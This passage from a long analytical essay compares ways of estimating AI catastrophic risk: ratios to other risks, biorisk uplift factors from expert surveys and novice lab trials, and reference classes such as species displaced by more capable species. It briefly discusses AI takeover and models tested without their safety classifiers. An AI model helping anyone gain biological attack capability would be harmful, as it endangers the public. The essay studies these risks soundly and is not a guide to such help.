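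Other people mainly disagree about the ratio itself. Brian Tomasik, commenting on the original blog version, GiveWell's *Differential technological development*, put the ratio close to 10. At that ratio, a rise in AI risk of 0.12% of its current level cancels the benefit of a one-year speed-up, and Tomasik concluded that, under the model, AI should not be sped up.

McAleese (2022) reaches the same conclusion with a similar model in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He distinguishes state risks, which accumulate for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from step risks, which occur once, during a dangerous transition. Asteroids and nuclear war are state risks, and the arrival of superintelligent AI is a step risk. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each year of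 research lowers that chance by about one percentage point.

One percentage point out of 50 is 2% of the risk, close to the 2.5% in Beckstead's example. Proportional progress in safety is therefore almost the same in both models, and their answers differ because McAleese starts with ten times as much AI risk. In his model, speeding up AI makes sense only if the other dangers add more than one percentage point of risk a year. At that rate, the chance that one of them would cause a catastrophe within 85 years is 57% (own calculation). The natural risks he cites, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, add only about 0.0001 points a year.

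McAleese argues that rough guesses are good enough because existential risks differ by several orders of magnitude. That holds when AI is compared with asteroids, but not when it is compared with all other risks combined. His model would favour faster AI if each year of research removed 0.1 points of AI risk instead of one, because 0.1 is less than the 0.165 points that the 2008 survey implies for other risks. That change is within the one order of magnitude of error he tolerates.

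The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more general argument for treating such results as sensitivity tests. He shows that the standard case for advancing progress depends on whether progress also brings forward the end of humanity. Because people know so little about whether it does, he suggests either studying the question or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

### What can go wrong

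Readers can easily mistake a table of possibilities for a forecast with error bars. Beckstead's middle row has a ratio of 1, and a reader may take its break-even increase of 1.18% as his best estimate, although his survey gave 3.29%. The middle row depends entirely on the range chosen. If the ratios had run from 0.01 to 1, the middle one would have been 0.1 and its break-even increase 11.76%, ten times as high. Beckstead's range runs equally far in both directions from 1, which is a reasonable way to avoid taking sides, but it still makes a ratio of 1 look like the natural starting point.

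*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) presents conditional results, counting only the interests of people alive today. If they have 40 years left on average and superintelligence would raise this to 1,400, building it immediately increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence would raise it only to 60 years, the threshold falls to 33% (own calculation from Bostrom's formula). In later tables, Bostrom varies the initial risk and the pace of safety work to find the best delay, which is usually a few years at most.

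Bostrom introduced the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by advising readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and said he had left the question of minimising existential risk for later. One commenter still expected people to quote the calculation as general support for acceleration. The mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*).

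A result that holds in most cells of a table isn't necessarily probable, because the count depends on which settings the table includes. Bostrom's abstract says that even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting" and recommends moving quickly to powerful AI, then pausing briefly, for "many parameter settings". This could be read to mean that those results are probable, but Bostrom deliberately included some settings that he calls "perhaps unrealistically extreme".

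Leaving the ratio open also does not change the model's other assumptions. The most important is that other risks are the same every year. A one-year speed-up avoids the risk in the year just before AI would have arrived, which may be far from the average for the century. Suppose AI would arrive in 2050 anyway, and only 4 of the 14 points of other risk fall before then. The speed-up then reduces risk by 4/35, or 0.11 points, because safe AI would have removed the later 10 points anyway. If all 14 points fall before 2050, the reduction is 0.40 points (own calculation). The ratio is 0.36 in both cases, but the first reduction is below the 0.125 points in Beckstead's example and the second is more than three times as high. Beckstead recognised this problem, pointing out that bringing AI forward from 2050 would do nothing about a nanotechnology that would not exist until 2060.

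A related problem is that the survey's 5% for AI must already include some guess about when AI will arrive and how well prepared people will be. Beckstead listed this among the limitations of his calculation, and another commenter on the GiveWell post, Michael Anuzis, thought it greatly undermined the result. Readers who supply their own ratio have the same problem, because their ratio also depends on an arrival date, which the speed-up then changes.

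The formula also counts the removal of other dangers as a benefit of AI even in the cases where AI kills everyone. This hardly matters at an AI risk of 5%, but at 50% the formula gives a break-even increase twice the true one (own calculation). The size of the AI risk, which seemed to cancel out, therefore matters for anyone who thinks AI is very dangerous. AI also might not remove the other dangers at all. Beckstead doubted that it would stop people from using nuclear weapons, and Tomasik added that less general AI could help small groups do more damage.

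### What the foundation does now

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Beckstead's post now carries an editor's note that some of its content may be outdated. The foundation's three 2025 essays on progress and AI safety do not use a ratio of AI risk to other risks. In the essay on funding both progress and safety, Berger and Oehlsen say they have no "uniform or simple answers" to conflicts between the two.

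Open Philanthropy expects the most likely outcome of AI to be good, but spends most of its AI budget on preventing the worst outcomes. It does so because those outcomes would be terrible, markets neglect them, and the foundation is very small compared with the AI industry. This reasoning doesn't require a ratio because it concerns where an extra dollar helps most, whereas Beckstead's question was about the best date for AI to arrive.

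That question is still open. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post in which their colleague Luke Muehlhauser asked whether accelerating AI would improve the odds of a good outcome or leave too little time to develop and test safeguards. He mentioned one possible benefit, that faster growth might make politics more cooperative, which Beckstead's model does not include. Given this uncertainty, the foundation at first funded research, institutions and training, including work by people who disagreed with one another. It now divides its grants into understanding what AI systems can do, building safeguards, and training people to respond.

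The third essay, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), does cite a fivefold rise in the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic if AI matched top virologists on certain tests. But this multiplier compares one danger with and without capable AI, rather than comparing AI with other dangers.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026) described spreading bets across work that seems "robustly good across many different futures". McAleese had recommended much the same, and it is a sensible approach when small changes in a model's inputs change its answer. Research on AI safety is worth funding whether the ratio is 0.1 or 10, even though the best policies on speed may be opposite in the two cases. The letter also reports that several of the foundation's longest-serving staff working on AI strategy left in 2025, and calls rebuilding an AI research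 team a potential priority.

The foundation still calculates the benefits of faster progress. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Clancy estimates that making US technological progress 5% faster for one year is worth about $1.2 trillion in higher incomes and longer lives. He subtracts nothing for catastrophic risk. He also built a web tool for such estimates, and according to Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), the team he leads uses a similar but not identical approach in its grantmaking. The $1.2 trillion comes to about $3,700 per American, so at the $10 million per life that US agencies use, an added one-time risk of death of about 0.04% would cancel the benefit (own calculation).

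## AI as a multiplier of biological risk

Estimating one risk by multiplying another makes most sense when the new danger acts by increasing the old one. If AI helps people carry out biological attacks that they could not manage alone, it increases an existing risk, which gives an analyst a causal reason to start from that risk and multiply it. A ratio of two forecasts, one for AI and one for engineered pandemics, only compares the two risks.

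The multiplier here is an uplift factor, the risk with AI divided by the risk without it. The risk that AI adds is then:

**added risk = (uplift factor − 1) × biological risk without AI**

An uplift factor of 1 means that AI adds no risk, whereas a scaling factor of 1 means that AI is as dangerous as the anchor. If the anchor risk is 0.01% a year, a scaling factor of 5 gives an AI risk of 0.05% a year. An uplift factor of 5 raises the anchor risk itself to 0.05%, so AI adds 0.04% a year.

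### A fivefold rise in expert forecasts

Coefficient Giving's fivefold figure matches the main result of a Forecasting Research Institute survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

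In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. Participants then made a new forecast for each of 13 possible AI capabilities, assuming AI had that capability by early 2026. If AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times as high. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

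This factor of 5 has an advantage over the factor from the tournament's experts, because the same people gave both numbers, for the same event in the same year. But it is not quite the risk with AI divided by the risk without it, because the 0.3% covers every way AI might develop by 2028, including the chance that it reaches the virologists' level. Suppose a forecaster thinks that chance is 10% and puts the risk at 1.5% if it happens. For her overall forecast to be 0.3%, the risk without the capability must be 0.17%, so her uplift factor is 9 (own calculation). The factor of 5 could also be too high, because someone told that AI will be this good at virology by 2026 may conclude that AI is advancing quickly in general and raise her forecast for that reason too.

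Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the conditional forecasts therefore imply a rise in the estimated risk from 0.3% to 1.5%.

A later survey did not show the fivefold rise, although AI had by then met the condition for it. After August 2025, the institute asked 77 other superforecasters and specialists about a slightly broader event, which also included outbreaks costing at least $1 trillion. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. These people may not have known about o3's result, or may have expected safeguards to hold.

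The factor of 5 also applies to epidemics far smaller than those in Clancy's estimate. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the increase from 0.3% to 1.5%, or 1.2 percentage points, would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year. For the increase to reach Clancy's lowest break-even value of 0.12% a year, the average epidemic would have to kill 10% of humanity (own calculation).

Multiplying Clancy's anchor by 5 instead would raise the experts' full pandemic risk from 0.0460% to 0.230% a year. That increase of 0.184 percentage points (own calculation) is above every break-even value. But the anchor covers pandemics that kill at least 80 million people, and nobody asked the experts whether AI would multiply the risk of those by 5. AI that helps a beginner make a known virus might add many moderate outbreaks but few that large. The tournament's pathogen forecasts also include whatever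 help from AI the participants expected, so multiplying them by 5 counts some of that help twice.

Uplift depends on policy as well as AI. The experts' median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals), and major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These safeguards reduce the uplift factor from 4.2 to 1.3 and remove about 90% of the added risk (own calculation). Anyone quoting an uplift factor should therefore state which safeguards were assumed.

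### How uplift passes through several stages

An attack has to succeed at several stages before it kills anyone, and AI may help with some and not others. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) made this objection to early studies of whether chatbots gave people useful biological information. Its judgement that AI posed no immediate risk concerned the models of 2024, but its call to analyse every stage still applies.

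The table shows why, using invented numbers. Multiplying the first four columns gives the yearly probability of an epidemic.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of technical success | Chance of escaping detection | Chance of starting an epidemic | Yearly probability | Uplift factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.1 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 0.10% | 1 |
| Technical success triples | 0.1 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.30% | 3 |
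| Attempts also double | 0.2 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.60% | 6 |
| Technical success triples, but police catch more attackers | 0.1 | 30% | 25% | 20% | 0.15% | 1.5 |

Tripling technical success triples the risk only if the other stages stay the same. If twice as many people also try because the odds are better, the two changes multiply and the risk rises sixfold. If the additional successes come mainly from careless people whom the police are more likely to catch, the lower chance of escaping detection may offset much of the increase. In the last row, the risk rises by only half. No stage's probability can exceed 100%, so AI could at most double the chance of escaping detection in this example.

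Even a reliable uplift factor applies only to the people AI helps. Accidents and state weapons programmes also contribute to biological risk, and AI may affect them differently. If the rest of the risk stays the same, then:

**overall factor = 1 + affected share × (uplift factor − 1)**

If lone attackers account for 20% of the risk and AI makes them five times as dangerous, the overall factor is 1.8.

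A fuller model of this kind comes from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the danger from individuals and groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years. His model multiplies six numbers:

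- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share who could do the laboratory work
- the share who could also overcome practical obstacles and avoid the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack starts an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

He estimates most of these separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science degrees, and everyone else. He arrives at a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic if AI provides no further help.

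In his main scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work from 1% to 11% and also helps with planning. The number of people capable of an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to 1.05%. The chance rises less because people with doctorates, who he thinks are much more likely to try, account for about 70% of the original risk, and AI only doubles their success rate (own calculation from his central values).

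Part of the sevenfold rise comes from Righetti's guess that people without doctorates would be twice as likely to try if they knew AI had improved their chances. Without that assumption, the risk rises only four- or fivefold (own calculation). He shows more clearly how success and motivation interact by varying the inputs for science graduates alone. Raising their chance of laboratory success to 10% gives fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year, and raising their chance of trying to one in a million gives fewer than 33,000. Making both changes gives more than 100,000.

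Expected deaths can rise by a much larger factor than the chance of an epidemic. In a further scenario, AI or other technology also makes epidemics deadlier and more likely to spread. The yearly chance of an epidemic is about nine times the original, but expected deaths rise 26-fold, from 2,000 to 52,000. Multiplying the original 2,000 deaths by nine would give only 18,000, missing about two-thirds of the expected deaths.

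Righetti's death figures are medians from simulations with widely varying results. In the original case, 90% of the results lie between 146 and 35,000 deaths a year. Annual mortality risk is calculated from the mean, which rare disasters pull far above the median. If the results follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the mean is about 8,000 deaths a year, compared with a median of 2,000. In the main AI scenario, the median is 14,000 and the mean is nearly 60,000, or about 0.0007% of humanity a year (own calculation). That is less than a hundredth of Clancy's lowest break-even value, but it doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable. Righetti leaves out larger groups and states, so he suggests treating his estimate as a lower bound on the biological risk from such AI.

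Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their medians rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, a factor of 6. The closeness of the factors 5, 6 and 7 is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's own estimates, and he had used the institute's survey, which he co-wrote, to choose some of his inputs.

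### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Experiments can measure part of an uplift factor directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five biology tasks without human guidance. Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

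The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a success ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by about three-quarters.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed success rate without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

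They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less confidence than the main comparison. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

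Multiplying AI's uplift on single tasks can overstate its uplift on a whole project, even inside one laboratory. If AI made each of the three core tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, independently of the others, success at all three would be 2.9 times as likely (own calculation). The statistical model's estimate is that success at all three was only 1.32 times as likely with AI. AI helped more with some tasks than others, and a person who is good at one task is likely to be good at the next, with or without AI.

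AI helped novices much more in computer-based tests than in the laboratory trial, where people also had to handle equipment and keep cells alive. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4 (own calculation). Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

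### Why task uplift is not mortality uplift

Even if the figure of 1.42 were precise, it would not mean that AI increases deaths by 42%. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. They warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a working laboratory or completed a whole project alone. The trial also could not measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, how many of them the police would stop, or how many people an epidemic would kill.

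Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict both the trial's results and the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to succeed without AI and 27% with it. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned that the trial had not found an increase this large, and they forecast again. Their view of the danger changed little. The median forecast of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 people did not change their forecast.

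The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026. If 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median forecast of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold task uplift raised the risk by a factor of 2.3. If 50% succeeded with AI, the median rose to 1.3%, so a tenfold uplift raised the risk by a factor of 4.3. Both results fit the formula above if roughly a third of the outbreak risk comes from people whom AI would help in this way (own calculation), although the forecasters may have had other reasons for expecting risk to rise less than task success.

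Their estimates of the original risk differed by far more than any of these factors. A quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. An analyst's choice of anchor could therefore matter much more than whether the uplift factor is 2 or 5.

The trial's results are also out of date as a guide to current AI. Its participants used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and gained access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls the result a "snapshot" in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and intends it as a baseline for later studies. The interval's upper limit of 2.62 applies to a typical laboratory task with those models and users, so newer models could exceed it. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.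 After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on written tests.

### Dangers that multiplication misses

A risk of zero stays at zero whatever the uplift factor. Clancy, for example, sets the yearly chance that an engineered virus wipes out humanity to 0% before the time of perils. Multiplying that by 5, or by 5,000, still gives 0%. If AI made such a virus possible ten years early, the calculation would miss the entire increase. (This differs from the zero-baseline assumption, which concerns AI's own existing risk.) New kinds of attack therefore need a term of their own:

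**biological risk with AI = uplift factor × existing risk + risk from new kinds of attack**

Someone has to estimate the second term directly. Replacing the zero with a tiny number such as one in a billion does not help, because the uplift factor would then have to be enormous, and nobody would have evidence for choosing any particular value.

Multiplying biological risk also omits every danger from AI that doesn't involve biology. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at RAND, a policy research organisation, describe several in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which they wrote for the US government after Congress required a review of the risks to human civilisation. They conclude that AI amplifies the risks from nuclear war and climate change as well as pandemics. They also warn that it could destabilise governments and economies, or leave people without control over their future.

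Their chart of the evidence separates AI's effects on existing risks from unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning very capable AI whose goals conflict with people's. An analyst can estimate the effects on existing risks with a multiplier, using a different anchor and uplift factor for each risk. Unaligned artificial general intelligence needs a separate estimate because there is no earlier risk to multiply.

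Willis and colleagues' assessment supports treating AI as an amplifier of biological risk, but it gives no uplift factors. They call the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and find little evidence or rigorous modelling to estimate it. For supervolcanoes, by contrast, they give a rate of about one supereruption every 15,000 years. They also find little evidence about the risk from laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens, so the baseline estimate of biological risk is uncertain too.

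Adding the amplified biological risk to a separate total for AI can count the same deaths twice. If someone uses AI to make a virus and it kills 100 million people, one forecaster may call it an AI disaster and another an engineered pandemic. A correct total subtracts the overlap:

**total risk = AI risk + biological risk − risk counted in both**

The overlap may be large enough to change a decision. The experts' total of 0.154% a year, made up of 0.116% for AI and 0.0385% for pandemics, is above two of Clancy's three break-even values. If the AI figure already includes all the deaths in the pandemic increase, the correct total is 0.116% (own calculation), which is below all three. The tournament's forecasts do not show how large the overlap is.

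Forecasters can avoid the problem by agreeing on a rule before they answer. They might count a pandemic as biological if a person released the pathogen, even with AI's help, and as an AI disaster if an AI system released it on its own. Another rule would work equally well if everyone applied it to both forecasts.

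## Changing the comparison risk: nuclear war, conventional war and species extinction

An analyst may prefer to anchor the estimate to war, natural disease or species extinction instead of engineered pandemics, because war and natural disease have long historical records and biologists know a good deal about how species die out. This choice changes the scaling factor enormously.

In 2024, seven forecasters from the group Samotsvety estimated the chance that various catastrophes would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. They gave AI 10%. The table compares this with some of the other causes.

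| Cause of over a million deaths in a year | Chance within ten years | AI's chance as a multiple (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| War of any kind | 23% | 0.43 |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 0.45 |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 4.0 |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 4.5 |
| Volcanic eruption | 1% | 10 |
| Asteroid impact | 0.02% | 500 |

Multiplying each ratio by its own anchor gives 10% again, but multiplying it by a different anchor can give an impossible probability. For example, multiplying the 23% for war by the ratio for biological weapons gives 104%.

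Good historical data on the comparison risk does not make the ratio more reliable. Samotsvety counted four pandemics of this size in the past century, which implies a 33.5% chance per decade, and its forecasters settled on 22%. One of them estimated 21.5% for war, using data on wars from 1400 to 2000. AI has no such record, and the six forecasts for it ranged from 1% to 40%. Dividing these two figures by the 2.2% for biological weapons gives factors of 0.45 and 18 (own calculation).

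The ratio also depends on how the forecasts are averaged. Samotsvety's detailed results, which differ slightly from its summary, use the geometric mean of the odds and give 9.7% for AI and 25% for war, a ratio of 0.39. A plain average leaves war at 25% but raises AI to 17%, because the AI forecasts vary so widely, and the ratio becomes 0.69 (own calculation).

### The death toll changes the ratio

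Like the Delphi study, Samotsvety used a threshold of a million deaths, far below the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. Forecasts that cover several death tolls show how much the choice of threshold can matter. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) combined Metaculus forecasts of population losses this century with guesses, mostly by Luisa Rodriguez, about whether the survivors would also die out.

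| This century | Kills over 10% of humanity | Kills over 95% | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9.6% | 7.2% | 2.84% |
| Nuclear war | 9.6% | 0.38% | 0.30% |
| Ratio (own calculation) | 1.0 | 19 | 9.5 |

Metaculus users thought AI and nuclear war were equally likely to kill a tenth of humanity, but they expected an AI catastrophe to be far deadlier. An analyst who applied the first column's ratio of 1 to extinction would estimate an AI extinction risk barely a tenth of the AI figure in the last column.

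Two forecasts can be inconsistent even when both come from the same website. Grilo noticed that Metaculus users gave a 7.2% chance of AI killing over 95% of humanity, but only a 4.16% chance of any cause, including AI, doing so.

### Nuclear war in the tournament

*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* (Grilo, 2024) lists the tournament's median forecasts of extinction from nuclear war. The table shows them beside the AI medians.

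| Extinction by 2100 | AI | Nuclear war | Ratio (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5.1 |
| Experts in each field | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 |

The two groups' extinction factors are much closer with nuclear war as the anchor than with engineered pathogens, where they were 38 and 3. That alone may not make nuclear war the better anchor, because only the ratios are close. The experts' nuclear forecast is still more than seven times the superforecasters'.

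The nuclear risk also changes over time. Superforecasters gave a 0.001% chance of extinction by 2030, and the average yearly risk they forecast up to 2100 is 7.6 times the yearly average up to 2030. Their median forecast for 2040 was 13,500 warheads, compared with 12,705 in 2022, so they did not expect many more weapons. Grilo infers that they expected nuclear wars to become more frequent or more likely to escalate, or humanity to become less able to survive one.

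### One chance in 170 billion

Grilo thinks all these nuclear forecasts are far too high. He estimates the annual risk of extinction through nuclear war at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about one in 170 billion. His estimate combines two numbers that are much further apart.

One is a yearly chance of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ that any war causes human extinction, which he derived from historical data on deaths among combatants. The other comes from multiplying three probabilities:

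- a 1.31% chance each year that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, from a Metaculus forecast of 29% before 2050
- a 4.22% chance that the world then cannot produce enough food
- a one-in-a-million chance that humanity dies out if it cannot

The product is 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰. Grilo's final figure is the geometric mean of this and the estimate from past wars.

The 4.22% comes from a simulation that varies the number of detonations, the share aimed at cities and the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere. Food production falls short when the soot exceeds 84 million tonnes. Grilo calculates that below that amount, everyone could still have about 1,900 calories a day if people shared food equally, wasted none at home and ate the crops now fed to livestock.

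The one-in-a-million figure is the weakest part. Grilo bases it on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. That lifespan gives the chance of extinction in an ordinary year, but he applies it to years of worldwide famine. He also cites Luke Oman, a co-author of a nuclear winter study, who guessed a 0.001% to 0.01% chance of extinction if 150 million tonnes of soot entered the stratosphere. Grilo finds this compatible with his own figure because his threshold involves much less soot. Using Oman's range instead would multiply the 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ by 10 to 100 (own calculation).

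Readers of Grilo's post objected that such a tiny number implies too much confidence. One argued that giving almost any weight to models with higher probabilities would greatly raise the estimate. Grilo answered that he had tried to allow for errors in his model through the one-in-a-million step, and that a person can be very uncertain and still have a very low best guess.

That answer may be enough for a best guess, but not for an annual mortality risk, which is a mean. The plain average of Grilo's two estimates is 47 times his final figure. Someone who gave 99% of the weight to his figure and 1% to the superforecasters' yearly risk up to 2050 would get a risk about 6,000 times his (own calculation).

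### Why a ratio cannot move to another anchor

Multiplying Grilo's nuclear estimate by the superforecasters' ratio of 5.1 gives an AI extinction risk of 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. In a population of eight billion, that is one expected death every four years (own calculation). If this estimate were right, the risk would be too small to merit much discussion.

The small product gives no information about AI. Let *A* be the superforecasters' AI risk, *N* their nuclear risk and *N*′ Grilo's nuclear risk. The analyst has calculated:

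**(*A*/*N*) × *N*′ = *A* × (*N*′/*N*)**

She has divided the superforecasters' AI risk by 1.6 million, the factor by which their estimate of nuclear risk over the century exceeds Grilo's. The two estimates differ because of disagreements about soot, harvests and whether people on remote islands would survive. A superforecaster whom Grilo persuaded on all these points would lower their nuclear forecast but keep most of their AI forecast. Their ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk would rise from 5 to about 8,000,000 (own calculation).

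Grilo does not apply the correction to AI either. He puts the annual risk of extinction from AI at 0.001%, which is about a fifth of what the superforecasters' forecast for the century implies and 1.69 million times his nuclear figure. Multiplying the superforecasters' nuclear risk by his ratio gives an annual risk of extinction from AI of 1,600% (own calculation).

Grilo's own estimates changed just as unevenly. Between 2022 and 2024, his estimate of the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war fell by a factor of more than six million, while his estimate for AI fell by a factor of 37 (own calculation). The ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk rose from 9.5 to 1.69 million, mainly because he changed his method for nuclear war.

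Combining sources would be justified if the forecasters had exaggerated both risks by the same factor. Grilo suspects that people tend to choose probabilities between 1% and 99% for events they do not understand, and he has little trust in the tournament's other extinction estimates either. But nobody has shown that the factor is the same, and his AI estimate implies that it differs.

### Conventional war

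Conventional war has a much longer record than nuclear war, but estimates of its worst outcomes differ even more. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo disputes an estimate by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who fitted a power law to past wars. In a power law, each doubling of the death toll makes a war rarer by the same factor, and no death toll is impossible. Under Braumoeller's curve, any one war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least eight billion people.

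If a war began every two years (an invented rate), that would be a 0.015% risk of extinction each year, more than two billion times Grilo's 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ (own calculation). Both men started from historical wars, but they disagree about the shape of the curve beyond the deadliest wars on record, where there are no data to show which of them is right.

A commenter on *Can a war cause human extinction?* agreed that some earlier estimates were too high but argued that Grilo had overcorrected. He suggested treating each war as a single event, because the years of a war are not independent of each other. He also distrusted a probability of one in 15 trillion years when a nuclear-armed state was fighting in Ukraine, because only extremely strong evidence could change a starting estimate that low.

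Another reader pointed out that someone could use the same method to dismiss the risk from AI. They could count the people killed by cars and factory machines, show that they are a tiny share of humanity, and conclude that AI, as another machine, is extremely unlikely to kill everyone. This argument is weak because it groups AI with cars, and more accident data would not fix that.

### Reference classes for AI

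A reference class is a set of past events used to judge a new one. Using one is like scaling by a factor of 1, because the analyst first assumes that AI is as dangerous as a typical member of the class and adjusts afterwards. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff assembled several reference classes for artificial general intelligence that surpasses humans. The table shows the chance of extinction within 50 years that each class implies.

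| Reference class | Weighted average | Lowest and highest estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Other alleged threats of extinction | 0.0054% | 0 to 0.056% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.072% | 0 to 0.52% |
| Defects in consumer products | 2.3% | Nearly 0 to 58.5% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Species displaced by a more capable species | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

(For AI systems so far, his summary gives a highest estimate of 0.104%, but that is his ten-year value. The table uses his yearly rate over 50 years.)

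The highest average is about 1,200 times the lowest. Converted to yearly risks, these averages are 0.14% for the species class, which is above two of Clancy's three break-even values, and 0.0001% for the class of alleged threats (own calculation). The choice of class can therefore determine the decision before the analyst considers anything specific to AI.

Freitas-Groff collected estimates for other alleged threats, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. He considers them a reasonable comparison because the case for extinction through AI also consists mostly of arguments, and because killing every human is hard whatever the cause. He still expects these estimates to be too low, since an AI pursuing a goal could be more thorough than an accident. They could also be too high, because scientists have studied these threats more closely than AI. And people can only observe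 a world in which they have survived natural disasters, which may make natural risks look smaller than they are.

The species class starts from the half of large animal species that died out after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff divides this by eight, the number of great ape species, because he knows of no extinctions that the other seven species caused. This gives 6.25%. Dividing by the 450 primate species instead gives 0.11%, and counting only humans leaves the figure at 50%, so the result depends on which animals count as relatively intelligent.

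He also has to convert the timescale of animal history to AI's first 50 years. He gives half the weight to an AI that spreads as slowly as a biological species, which would cause almost no extinctions in that time, and half to one that moves at the speed of its computations.

Freitas-Groff gives species extinction the most weight, because people already compare humanity's future under AI with the fate of gorillas under humanity. If greater intelligence tends to endanger those with less, the effect should be visible among animals. But hunting and disease may have little in common with the dangers from AI, and unlike humans with AI, animals did not design the species that displaced them.

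Grilo also starts from species extinction, taking the one-in-a-million yearly chance that a typical mammal species dies out and raising it tenfold for other reasons to reach 0.001% for AI. Freitas-Groff's species average is about 140 times that (own calculation), largely because he counts what happened to animals that met humans, whereas Grilo starts from a species' extinction risk in an ordinary year.

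AI most obviously belongs among inventions, but none has ever wiped out humanity. With no extinctions among *n* threatening inventions, Freitas-Groff's formula gives:

**chance of extinction = 1 / (2 + 2*n*)**

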